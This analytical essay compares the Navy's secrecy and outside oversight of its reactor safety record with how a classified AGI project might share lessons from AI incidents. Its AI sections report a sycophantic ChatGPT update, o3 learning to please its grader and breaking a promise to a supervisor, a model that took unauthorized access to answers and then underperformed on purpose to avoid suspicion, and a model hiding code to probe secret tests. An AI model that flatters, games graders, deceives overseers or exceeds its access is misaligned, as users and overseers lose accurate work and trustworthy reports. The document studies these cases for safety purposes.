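The people who wrote the new rules could read the court's report, so secrecy did not delay the main reforms. It mostly hurt people who came later, such as the Navy's own submarine safety instructors, who could not easily use the full record. In USNI News' *Panel* (2021), Bryant said that these instructors could finally take the documents home, read them and use them in class.

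The delay also made it harder to test the Navy's explanation. Most of the court's witnesses had probably died by the time their testimony came out. Rule wrote that the Office of Naval Intelligence still had a copy of his recording in 2007. If the Navy had released that copy then, other experts might have been able to check his analysis.

The secrecy's effect on families' trust is harder to measure. In 1963 the Joint Committee's staff director already thought the Navy owed them a public account. In 2020 Bruce Harvey, whose father was Thresher's captain, was still trying to get a letter of his mother's from the Navy. The secrecy also encouraged suspicions that the released papers did not support. After about 3,000 pages had come out, Bryant told the Associated Press that there was "no coverup" and "no smoking gun" (*Skipper: Docs show no coverup in submarine sinking*).

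The answer also mattered to the workers at Portsmouth, because the official account implies that a bad joint in a submarine they had built and repaired probably led to the deaths of everyone aboard, including their colleagues. Rule thinks his recording would clear them, but as of 2023 the Navy had not produced it.

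## Who could check the Navy's account of its own safety

Most of what outsiders knew about safety at Naval Reactors (NR) came from NR. They could judge its practices by trying them. But they studied NR because they believed its reactors had an exceptional record, and very few of them could check the record.

### Reviews by the civilian regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse to license a commercial power station, fine its owner or order it to shut down. The NRC has none of these powers over a naval reactor, because the rules that give Naval Reactors responsibility for its own safety standards also exempt it from the NRC.

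NR asks for reviews anyway. As NASA described the process, NRC staff and the commission's expert advisory panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, read NR's classified accident analyses for each new type of plant. They compare particular features with the best current civilian designs. A 2005 White House assessment, *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration*, adds that the NRC reviews each new reactor core before NR operates it.

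These reviewers can see the numbers that NASA left out of its report, so they can judge whether NR has applied its principles well. At least once, NR ordered modifications to one of its land-based reactors because NRC staff were concerned that it did not meet certain limits on the radiation that could escape in an accident.

Another land-based reactor, in Idaho, did not meet the usual rule for where a reactor can be built. The rule assumes that an accident releases 15 percent of the radioactive fission products, and under that assumption the dose at the edge of the site would have been too high. The NRC concluded that the reactor met the intent of the rule because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good. That seems sensible for a remote site. But NR, unlike a power company, could have gone ahead without the NRC's agreement.

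These reviews were the only outside safety assessments that NASA listed, and they covered only the design. A submarine's reactor plant can run for decades, and in that time no NRC inspector checks how the crew operates it or how a shipyard repairs it.

NR also seems to receive more safety information from outside than it shares. Between January 1988 and August 1990, NR's Bettis laboratory reviewed 360 NRC documents about faults in civilian equipment and found 30 that applied to its own reactors. NR publishes no comparable series of bulletins for power companies.

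### The congressional audit of 1990 and 1991

The most thorough outside check began with complaints from people near Knolls, one of NR's laboratories. In March 1989 the Schenectady Gazette ran a three-day series about Knolls, based on more than 100 freedom of information requests. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, says the series showed widespread radiation and asbestos violations. That August, House subcommittee chairman Mike Synar asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate allegations of unsafe conditions at the laboratory.

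GAO (1991) had full access to NR's records and 14 months to use it, neither of which NASA's team had a decade later. The auditors wrote to more than 4,000 people who worked at Knolls, inviting them to report problems at an office in Albany on weekends or after work. A nuclear engineer on the team studied the reactor designs. When an employee said an area was contaminated, the auditors measured the radiation themselves. They also checked the exposure records of 153 workers and traced 78 waste shipments through the paperwork.

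GAO concluded that Naval Reactors' laboratories and land-based reactors were safe. Nobody had exceeded the federal radiation limit of 5 rem a year since at least 1967, and none of the nine reactors had ever had an accident that damaged its fuel. GAO told Congress that it had found "no significant deficiencies," and its final report made no recommendations.

The auditors read about 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports, so their conclusion about accidents depends partly on how they chose them. Their selection included every report since the start of 1988, every report about certain safety systems, and every report since 1983 that NR had rated as slightly more significant than the rest. This was more likely to turn up a bad accident than choosing at random. If 20 of the 12,000 reports had described serious events, a random selection of 1,700 would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the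 time. But the auditors relied on NR's own ratings for some of the older reports, and they could not have found unreported events this way.

The auditors did confirm one serious failure. For three months in 1986, sailors removed asbestos at Kesselring, a training site that Knolls ran, while airborne asbestos exceeded federal limits. An NR board blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Knolls responded by writing asbestos procedures that followed NR's radiation controls as closely as possible. Until then, the site had not applied its careful radiation methods to another hazard in the same buildings, which shows that NR's lessons did not always spread easily even inside NR.

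GAO (1980) had earlier examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at NR's training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including a claim that people there had breathed asbestos dust. Ten years later, GAO's asbestos specialist visited every NR laboratory and training site except Windsor.

A larger gap was that the audit did not cover ships or shipyards, where most of NR's reactors were. The training reactors rarely ran at full power, and the seven still operating together produced less power than one typical civilian reactor. The auditors could not learn from the training reactors how a crew would handle a reactor problem far from port, or whether a shipyard behind schedule was cutting corners.

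### How one audit became several endorsements

Other organizations have relied on GAO's work ever since, including NASA in its 2003 report on NR. In September 2003, Conway, the chairman of the safety board for nuclear weapons plants, praised NR. He based this on NR's own yearly reports and on NASA's account, which an NR official had helped to check. His board had no authority to inspect NR.

The White House assessment gave NR full marks for having regular independent evaluations. Most of the evaluations it listed were NR's own audits, including the two laboratories' audits of each other. The list also included audits by the Energy Department's inspector general, who is more independent. NR seems to have written at least part of the assessment, because some of the answers refer to NR as "we."

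In May 2026, Mueller and colleagues were still quoting the 1991 audit as their example of an outside review. They also use it to defend Congress's decision to exclude people who had done naval reactor work at NR's laboratories from a compensation program. Congress created the program in 2000 for people whose work on nuclear weapons had damaged their health. The excluded workers have to claim through the states. They have filed seven claims for radiation injuries, and one succeeded. That could mean very few people were hurt, or that it is hard to prove decades later what caused a cancer.

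In 2003, someone deciding whether to trust NR could have found praise from NASA, a federal safety board and Congress's auditors at GAO. Of the three, only GAO had searched the records for problems, and it had finished 12 years earlier.

### What outsiders can test in the yearly reports

NR publishes yearly reports on radiation exposure, environmental monitoring and workplace safety. The exposure report for its Energy Department sites contains many figures that a reader can check against each other. In 2025 the people monitored at these sites received a total of 25.4 rem, an average of 0.005 rem each, which implies that NR monitored about 5,000 people. The average rose from 0.004 rem the year before, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to work on shutting down an old training reactor at Kesselring. The 2025 average was still a thousandth of the federal limit.

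A careful reader can also find a mistake. The summary gives the average dose over a person's whole time at these sites as less than 0.3 rem, but a later section gives it as about 1 rem, perhaps because NR reused a figure for shipyard workers. NR uses the higher figure to calculate that radiation raises an average worker's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent, but the lower figure would raise it to only about 20.01 percent. The mistake makes NR look slightly worse, so it probably wasn't meant to mislead.

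Consistent figures could still be false, but medical research provides a partial check. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University followed 372,047 workers from shipyards that serviced nuclear ships, using records from 1957 to 2011. Workers exposed to radiation died of cancer slightly less often than unexposed colleagues. If the Navy had hidden large doses for decades, the study might well have shown more cancer among the exposed workers.

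The study is less useful for detecting small effects. In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers found a higher relative risk of some lung and airway cancers, which smoking or asbestos could explain. Asbestos diseases were more common in both groups of shipyard workers than in the general population. The research is not completely independent, because the Navy supports it, but the Navy would find it much harder to influence death rates than its own incident reports.

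Outsiders have the most power over pollution, which they can test for without knowing how a reactor works. State and federal environmental agencies can inspect NR's laboratories and training sites. New York's environmental agency did so 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990, sometimes without warning, and found nothing reportable. In July 1990 Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation to Bettis because old waste had polluted the groundwater. New York's health department also monitored the air near Knolls and Kesselring and helped test the Mohawk River for radioactivity.

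Naval Reactors' *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) is harder to verify from outside. It covers subjects such as medical programs, professional staffing and the ability to respond to emergencies. Outsiders can compare these arrangements with those of other employers, but they can't see whether people follow them.

The following table compares NR's main claims by how much of each an outsider can test.

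| NR's claim | What outsiders can test | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Its sites do not harm the environment | Air, soil and water near the sites | Small releases at sea |
| Workers receive low doses | Trends, consistency and long-term health | Individual measurements |
| No reactor accident has harmed the public | Whether there was a large release near land | Damage that stayed inside a plant |
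| Crews and shipyards correct small problems | Very little | The incident reports and repairs |
| A serious accident is very unlikely | Very little | Safety margins and accident analyses |

The last claim matters most to anyone copying NR's methods, and we cannot settle it from the accident record. Even if NR has had no accidents in its 7,600 reactor-years and the risk has stayed constant, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 96 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the evidence for that is in the classified analyses.

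### Bradken's false steel tests

The longest-running failure to become public involved test results that SUBSAFE relies on as evidence. Bradken was the Navy's main supplier of cast high-strength steel for submarines, and shipbuilders used its castings to make hulls. According to KNKX (2022), a public radio station, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017. The tests were meant to show that the steel would not fail in a collision or in some wartime conditions.

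The Justice Department counted more than 240 batches of steel with false test results, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, according to The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*.

In 2017 an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed somebody had altered test records. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies, but prosecutors alleged that the company then misleadingly suggested they were not fraud. Bradken settled for $10.8 million in 2020. Thomas pleaded guilty the next year, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison.

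The fraud began around the time the Navy was reforming SUBSAFE to correct complacency, and continued through three decades of stricter audits. NASA's questions for tracing a critical component included a request for toughness test data. An auditor who asked for that data on one of Thomas's castings could have received a complete, signed record showing that the steel had passed.

Independently retesting a random sample of the steel would have been a better check, and the Navy could have done it without suspecting anyone. If half the batches had false results, a random sample of five would have included at least one of them about 97 percent of the time.

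The public learned a good deal about the fraud because prosecutors had to explain it in court. Johnson's *Metallurgist gets 2.5 years for faking tests on sub parts* reports that, according to the Navy, the fraud affected 30 submarines and cost nearly $14 million to assess. Fox News reported that the assessment took 50,000 engineering hours. Nobody alleged that a hull had failed, but the government did not identify the submarines. A foundry or another navy could learn how the fraud worked and how long it went unnoticed, but not how much weaker the steel was.

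### Failures in training, operation and welding

Two other cases involved NR's own rules for the people who run reactors. In 2007 Navy inspectors discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry for at least a month and falsified the records. Incorrect water chemistry can slowly corrode the plant. The Navy removed the captain and confirmed the main facts that October, but did not publish the reactor's chemistry data.

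The cheating at NR's training site near Charleston, South Carolina, lasted much longer. Enlisted sailors who wanted to qualify as instructors on the training reactors had been sharing answers to a written exam. The Navy announced the problem in February 2014, after a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. By August investigators had traced the cheating back to at least 2007 and implicated 78 people. The Navy was expelling at least 34 of them.

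The cheating at the training site is stronger evidence against NR's methods than the Hampton case, where an inspection caught the problem fairly soon. NR depends on training more than most organizations do. It evaluated its training sites every two years, so it should have evaluated this one about three times during the cheating. An evaluator who looked at exam scores would have seen only that the sailors were passing.

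In the most recent case, in 2024, the Newport News shipyard told the Navy that some of its welders had knowingly not followed the required procedures. Navy leaders told Congress that the work affected 26 ships, including three already in service, which the Navy judged safe to operate. The shipyard had found the problem through its own checks, and the news became public within days after it told the Navy. It is unclear how long the welders had been doing this or whether any of the welds were in reactor systems.

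In all four cases, people inside the Navy or its suppliers found the problem first. This supports NR's view that outsiders are not the main protection against mistakes. But Bradken's fraud lasted 32 years and the cheating lasted at least seven, and both were discovered because one employee or sailor noticed something and spoke up. Protecting people who speak up may be as useful as another audit.

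These are also only the cases that became public. They involved misconduct, which the Navy could describe without explaining how a reactor works. None reveals a fault in a reactor's design, so they cannot show how open NR would be about one.

### Whether secrecy hides problems

Critics argue that NR sets its own rules, checks its own work and decides what the public can know about the results. NR could therefore hide a mistake by classifying it. The allegations about Knolls made this suspicion more serious, and Synar asked GAO to investigate.

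The auditors read thousands of classified documents and picked out 11 that they thought did not need to be secret. When they asked NR to look again, it declassified six and lowered the protection on two more. One of the 11 described a crane that had rolled ten feet in high winds. Another was about an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. But NR had left reports of chemical spills, asbestos problems and radioactive contamination unclassified. GAO concluded that NR classified too much out of caution, not to avoid embarrassment.

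This is good evidence that NR was not routinely using secrecy to hide embarrassing events at its laboratories. But the auditors did not choose the documents at random, and their test would not work for the problems that matter most. A report of a dangerous flaw in a reactor core would contain design information, so NR could correctly classify it. Honest and dishonest officials would make the same decision, and the public would not learn of the flaw either way.

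NR had reasons for being strict. Its deputy director told the auditors that secrecy preserved a military advantage and kept reactor technology from spreading. He also said that nuclear-powered ships visited more than 50 countries and US dependencies, whose governments accepted them on the assurance that the Navy would follow the same safety practices there as at home. A serious accident could close those ports to the ships, which gives NR a strong reason to prevent accidents but also a reason to keep quiet about smaller ones.

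NR can also argue that few outsiders know enough to regulate it. In 2005 it was the only US agency that designed and built reactors, and no American company had built a plant in 25 years. This is a fair argument against handing control to people with less experience, but a weaker one against letting them review NR's work, since NRC staff found a real problem in one of its designs.

The critics were right about asbestos, and GAO agreed with them that secrecy had added to public mistrust. The critics were probably wrong that NR's laboratories were dangerous places to work in 1990. Neither side could show the public much evidence about the safety of the reactors at sea.

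Congress could narrow this gap without declassifying anything. GAO's auditors had clearances, read what they wanted and published a report that revealed no reactor designs. A similar audit of ships and shipyards would give outsiders an independent account of the part of NR's record they understand least.

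## Whether an AI incident can be explained without revealing how the system was built

The argument that a classified AGI project could share its safety lessons as the Navy did has four premises:

1. The project will learn things from its own failures that other developers need to know.
2. The project can explain those lessons without giving away design information.
3. Other developers can act on the lessons in that form.
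4. The project will choose to release them.

Other developers benefit only if all four are true. The Navy's exchange with NASA supports them for lessons about safety practices, but it is poor evidence about lessons from incidents. AI may also be a harder case than submarines, because the faults in an AI model often come from the same training that makes it useful.

### Who has proposed a centralized project

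In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness that AI companies could not protect their secrets from China without something like a government project. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) asks what would make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any technical worker to be able to halt a training run that looks dangerous, and wants staff to have a formal way to contest decisions. A board of technical experts, with powers from Congress, would have to approve each new stage of training and each new use of a model inside the project. Other staff would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, plan for crises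 with other countries, and develop ways to verify treaties. The project would also limit the share of its research that AI systems could run.

Most of these measures get information to the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests only a few ways for information to leave the project. The Defense Department's inspector general could cover the project in reports that become public within 60 days, with the secrets removed. The team working on treaty verification could sit outside the main project, with looser security, and collaborate with other countries. She says that if the United States paused its work because of a catastrophic risk, it should tell China and ideally provide evidence. She does not propose publishing lessons from incidents for other developers.

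The project might have few other American developers to share its lessons with. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might be able to claim so much computing power that nobody else in the country could train a leading model. The developers who most needed those lessons would then be abroad.

Nobody seems to have worked out the naval analogy in print. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, on subjects such as the atomic bomb, deterrence, arms control and the regulation of power stations, but her review does not discuss naval propulsion. The closest work is *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which uses SUBSAFE as an example of how to certify a dangerous system, not of how a secret program can share what it learns. It also shows that even a public lesson can change as people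 pass it on, because it describes SUBSAFE's separation of powers as a split between design, materials and fabrication, instead of between the three offices that can stop a certification.

Online, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* also mentions Rickover's program as something to look into, and *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* discusses the separate dispute over whether such methods suit AI at all.

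### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

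Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin," and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* said it gave outsiders little new information. Within days the company published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good report on a computer outage.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked good on their own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

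OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before release, and it decided to rely on the test results and user feedback over the expert testers' impressions.

OpenAI could have explained this at three levels of detail:

| Level | The explanation | What a safety team could do with it | What a rival could do with it |
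|---|---|---|---|
| Practice lesson | Let testers' doubts stop a release, even when the scores look good | Change its own release rules | Avoid the same embarrassment |
| Cause | A new reward based on user ratings weakened the one that kept flattery in check | Test for flattery whenever it changes the balance of rewards | Learn which kinds of reward OpenAI combines |
| Training details | The weight of each reward, the ratings data and how OpenAI built its main signal | Reproduce the fault and try out fixes | Copy a working method and skip much of the trial and error |

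OpenAI published the practice lesson and the cause but withheld the training details. The cause is probably the most useful part for another company, since it shows where to look for the fault. Publishing it also revealed little, because OpenAI had written about training models on human preferences as early as 2017. If the new reward had been a secret invention, stating the cause would have revealed it.

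The Navy rarely had to reveal secrets to explain the loss of Thresher. It could blame a brazed pipe joint without explaining what made the submarine quiet or how its reactor worked, because the joint had nothing to do with either. If a model's reward signals caused an incident, explaining it could reveal how the developer made the model good at its job, because those signals are a large part of what makes it so.

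Leaving out the details also made the explanation harder to check. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part." Outsiders could not retrain the model with the new reward removed to see whether the flattery went away, so they had to take OpenAI's explanation on trust, much as the public did with the Navy's account of the flooding.

### A model that learned to please its grader

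In July 2026 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published evidence of a subtler fault. When a company trains a model to write code, an automated grader usually scores the results. The model can score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards. Both usually produce the same behavior, so nobody can tell which the model has learned.

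Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by making the grader and the developers appear to disagree:

1. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.
2. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.
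3. They trained one copy of a saved version on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The earliest version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the latest version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

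Højmark and colleagues ran a similar comparison on trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over the users or developers also grew during training. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

| Level | The explanation | What a safety team could do with it | What a rival could do with it |
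|---|---|---|---|
| Practice lesson | Audit a model during training as well as at the end | Schedule audits of its own saved versions | Very little |
| Cause | Reinforcement learning made the model follow its grader more | Look for places where its graders reward the wrong thing | Fix its own graders and get a more capable model |
| Training details | The tasks, graders and amount of training that produced o3 | Find out which tasks made the problem worse | Copy much of how OpenAI trained o3 |

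The practice lesson comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter version on OpenAI's blog. OpenAI and Apollo also published what they considered the most likely cause, without claiming it was proven. They did not publish what someone would need to rebuild o3.

This finding supports the premise that a secret project would learn things that others need. Only people with access to OpenAI's saved versions could have measured how the fault grew, but other companies have seen related signs. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found traces of grader awareness in about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the model wrote nothing about being graded. Other developers would probably be using similar methods. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which concluded that key ideas about AI would leak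 even with wartime security and that rivals would stay close behind.

Secrecy could make it harder for the project to learn from its own incidents, though. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) predicts that such a project would divide its work between laboratories, with few people allowed into more than one. An engineer who saw a model cheat might not know how another group had built the grader.

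### A test that other developers can use

Højmark and colleagues also published their test, which may be more useful than any of their explanations. They describe how to write the documents, how many to use (about 4,600 for each party's preference), and how to keep the two sides balanced. A company can run the test on its own models without knowing how OpenAI trained o3. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the method could also detect flattery or secret loyalties.

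Outsiders can partly check the test too. Højmark and colleagues tried it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, after training each to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. However, in three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers think they had trained that version less thoroughly.

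The test still takes skill, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the results became reliable. If another company ran the test and found nothing, it could not tell whether its model was fine or its documents were bad. Someone from the original team could probably help, as former naval officers did at nuclear power stations, but a classified project might not let its staff talk to outsiders.

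The result for o3 also comes from a single training run. A company that wanted to know when to expect the same problem would need to know how much training o3 had received between the saved versions, and on what kinds of tasks. A secret project would want to protect this kind of detail.

### Explanations that leave out the training

People can often describe what a model did without explaining how it was built. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. The model then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." That June, METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its practice submissions to learn about a secret set of tests.

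Another developer can learn from both cases to guard its answers and look for suspicious submissions, and neither account reveals how to train the model. Both are also much more specific than Storm Kauffman's account of a faulty circuit at Naval Reactors.

A project could also reproduce its problem in a model that is already public. This would be much easier than building a harmless public copy of a faulty naval reactor. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this when they built a replica of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. Human teams had tried to discover what was wrong with the original. Sheshadri and colleagues released the replica with the data so that anyone could practice finding the fault.

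A fault reproduced in a public model may not behave like the original. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, trained two public models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's coding style depended on the grader's preferences. The average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A fault that appears only in a very capable secret model might not appear in a public one at all.

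A trained model's weights are the easiest secret to steal, but they are also easy to leave out of an explanation. They are a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Nobody needs the weights to understand why ChatGPT flattered people. Sella Nevo, who led a study of how to protect weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model. Some safety researchers could therefore work outside the tightest security and speak more freely.

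### Explanations that give something away

Training methods are much harder to leave out of an explanation. Situational Awareness argues that they need protection years before the weights do, and names reinforcement learning, self-play (a model improving by practicing against itself) and synthetic data (training data generated by models) as the most important areas. The fault in o3 seems to have come from reinforcement learning, and the fault in ChatGPT came partly from it.

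Aschenbrenner distinguishes between the basic idea behind a breakthrough and the details of making it work, which perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know. A project could release the idea and protect the details. But he also warns that many of the most important secrets could be passed on in a short conversation. If so, an honest paragraph about the cause of an incident might reveal one.

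Suppose the project discovered that having models set problems for each other made them much better at research, but also taught them to hide their mistakes. The project could warn other developers to look for hidden mistakes, but it could not explain the cause without revealing that the method improved research. A rival who knew that could stop spending money on methods that didn't work.

An AI incident can also reveal what the model can do, whereas a foreign navy can't learn how quiet a submarine is from news of a bad weld. If a secret model escaped from its test environment through an unknown software flaw, rivals would learn from even a one-sentence account that it could find such flaws.

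Fixes can be valuable to rivals as well. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, also improve a model's performance. A company that learned how to stop its model from cheating on coding tests would probably also make the model better at programming. That would be good for the company's customers, but the secret project might see sharing the fix as helping the competition.

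Some tests are also unsafe to publish. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for government AI safety institutes, warns that detailed methods for finding a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse those abilities. This risk is much greater for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon than for a test of flattery.

A project could therefore usually describe what its model did and often share a way to test for it. Explaining why it happened or how to prevent it would be riskier, which is a serious limit because an incident lesson is supposed to include both. For now, the warning may be the most useful part, since nobody has a reliable way to prevent grader-pleasing. Højmark and colleagues think training on more varied tasks may fail, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will keep getting high scores.

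Waiting would make it safer to explain an incident's cause. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and had released newer models by the time the finding about o3 came out 19 months later. The Navy had reason to protect Thresher's design for much longer, because the submarine's sister ships stayed in service. An AGI project could perhaps explain an incident fully after a year or two, but other developers might make the same mistake in the meantime.

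### A safety tool built from classified knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which includes Naval Reactors, has already helped a private company build an AI safety tool from knowledge it could not fully share. It worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that flags conversations in which people try to use Claude to develop nuclear weapons.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects like nuclear energy or medicine. They kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier.

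The two sides then had to test the classifier. NNSA could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example questions from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying conversations, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These figures imply that about three quarters of the test conversations were worrying. In ordinary use of Claude, almost all conversations are harmless, so the rate of false alarms matters much more than the overall accuracy.

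The test was too small to measure that rate well. If Anthropic used 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those discussions. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published how many real conversations the classifier flagged or missed.

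This is good evidence that experts can turn secret knowledge into something useful without revealing all of it. A classified AGI project could similarly write a list of warning signs for a dangerous model, let companies build their own detectors, and tell them how well the detectors did on its secret cases. The companies would get a working tool without learning what had happened inside the project.

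However, the secrets in this case were about nuclear weapons, not AI training. Anthropic needed to recognize a worrying question, which is easier than understanding why a model deceives people. Companies would also have to trust the project's scores. And if a detector were easy to obtain, a rival could test thousands of examples on it to work out roughly what the project was worried about.

NNSA also had good reason to help, because it wants to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and does not compete with Anthropic. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include its competitors. It had little to lose by sharing it, because few customers choose an AI model for its ability to discuss nuclear weapons.

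### Why a project might keep its lessons to itself

The Navy risked very little by teaching NASA, because NASA does not build warships and a rule about signed weld records would not help a foreign navy find an American submarine. A classified AGI project, however, would have to share its lessons with competitors. If the government had taken over or shut out other American developers, the most important competitors would probably be in China.

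Rivals sometimes help each other with safety. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared their basic designs with the Soviet Union. Both countries were safer if neither had an accidental launch, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

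More complicated technology is harder to share. Hatz summarizes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that for complex systems the two sides had to work closely together and trust each other, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Advice to audit a model during training is as easy to share as an early permissive action link. Showing a rival how to redesign its reward system would be much closer to the complex cases.

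Bucknall and colleagues think that shared safety protocols and ways to verify agreements are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Neither requires a country to explain what went wrong with its best model.

A project might also worry that rivals would use its help to move faster. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to make AGI safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. Someone who believed this could cite safety as a reason to share almost nothing.

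Aschenbrenner gives an example from the 1940s of how much secrecy can achieve. The physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. German scientists made a faulty measurement, had no published result to check it against, and gave up on graphite. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their bomb project.

The United States wanted the German project to fail, so it gained from leaving the error uncorrected. An AGI project might also benefit if a rival wasted a year on the wrong method. But if the rival wrongly believed that its model was safe, an accident could hurt people everywhere, including in the United States. The project would have to correct some of its rival's mistakes while leaving others uncorrected, and the same experiment might be relevant to both kinds.

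Companies already publish unflattering findings that their competitors can read, as OpenAI did with o3 and Anthropic did with Mythos. This is the best evidence that an AGI project might share its lessons too. But companies have to reassure customers and regulators, and they want to hire researchers who like to publish. A classified project would have fewer of these reasons to share what it learned.

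A secret project would also face less outside pressure to explain an incident. OpenAI could not hide the update that made its model flatter users from the hundreds of millions of people using it, and it published a fuller account only after critics complained about the first. The Navy could not hide the loss of Thresher either. If a secret model deceived its testers and nobody outside the project noticed, no users or families would be asking for an explanation.

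Congress could require the project to report its incidents to someone outside it. The inspector general's reports that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would be a start, but the project's officials might have a lot of influence over what is removed from them. In the Thresher case, the Navy withheld even pages that its own reviewers had declassified.

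## Whether naval safety methods fit AI development

Even if a classified AGI project published its safety lessons, other developers might not be able to use them. SUBSAFE deals with welds, valves and hull plates, which engineers understand well. AI developers, by contrast, train a model on huge amounts of data and then have to test it to find out what it can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes such models as "grown", because nobody has a complete blueprint of how they work inside.

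Four parts of the naval approach may have counterparts in AI: a narrow purpose with a clear boundary, requirements that people can meet, evidence that others can verify, and someone with the power to refuse.

### A narrow purpose and a boundary

SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery from it. Sullivan told Congress that helping the submarine complete its mission was "simply a side benefit."

AI companies have also started to narrow their aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twenty that have promised to publish policies on how they will test their models for a few severe risks and what safeguards they will use. Twelve of them had published a policy by 2025.

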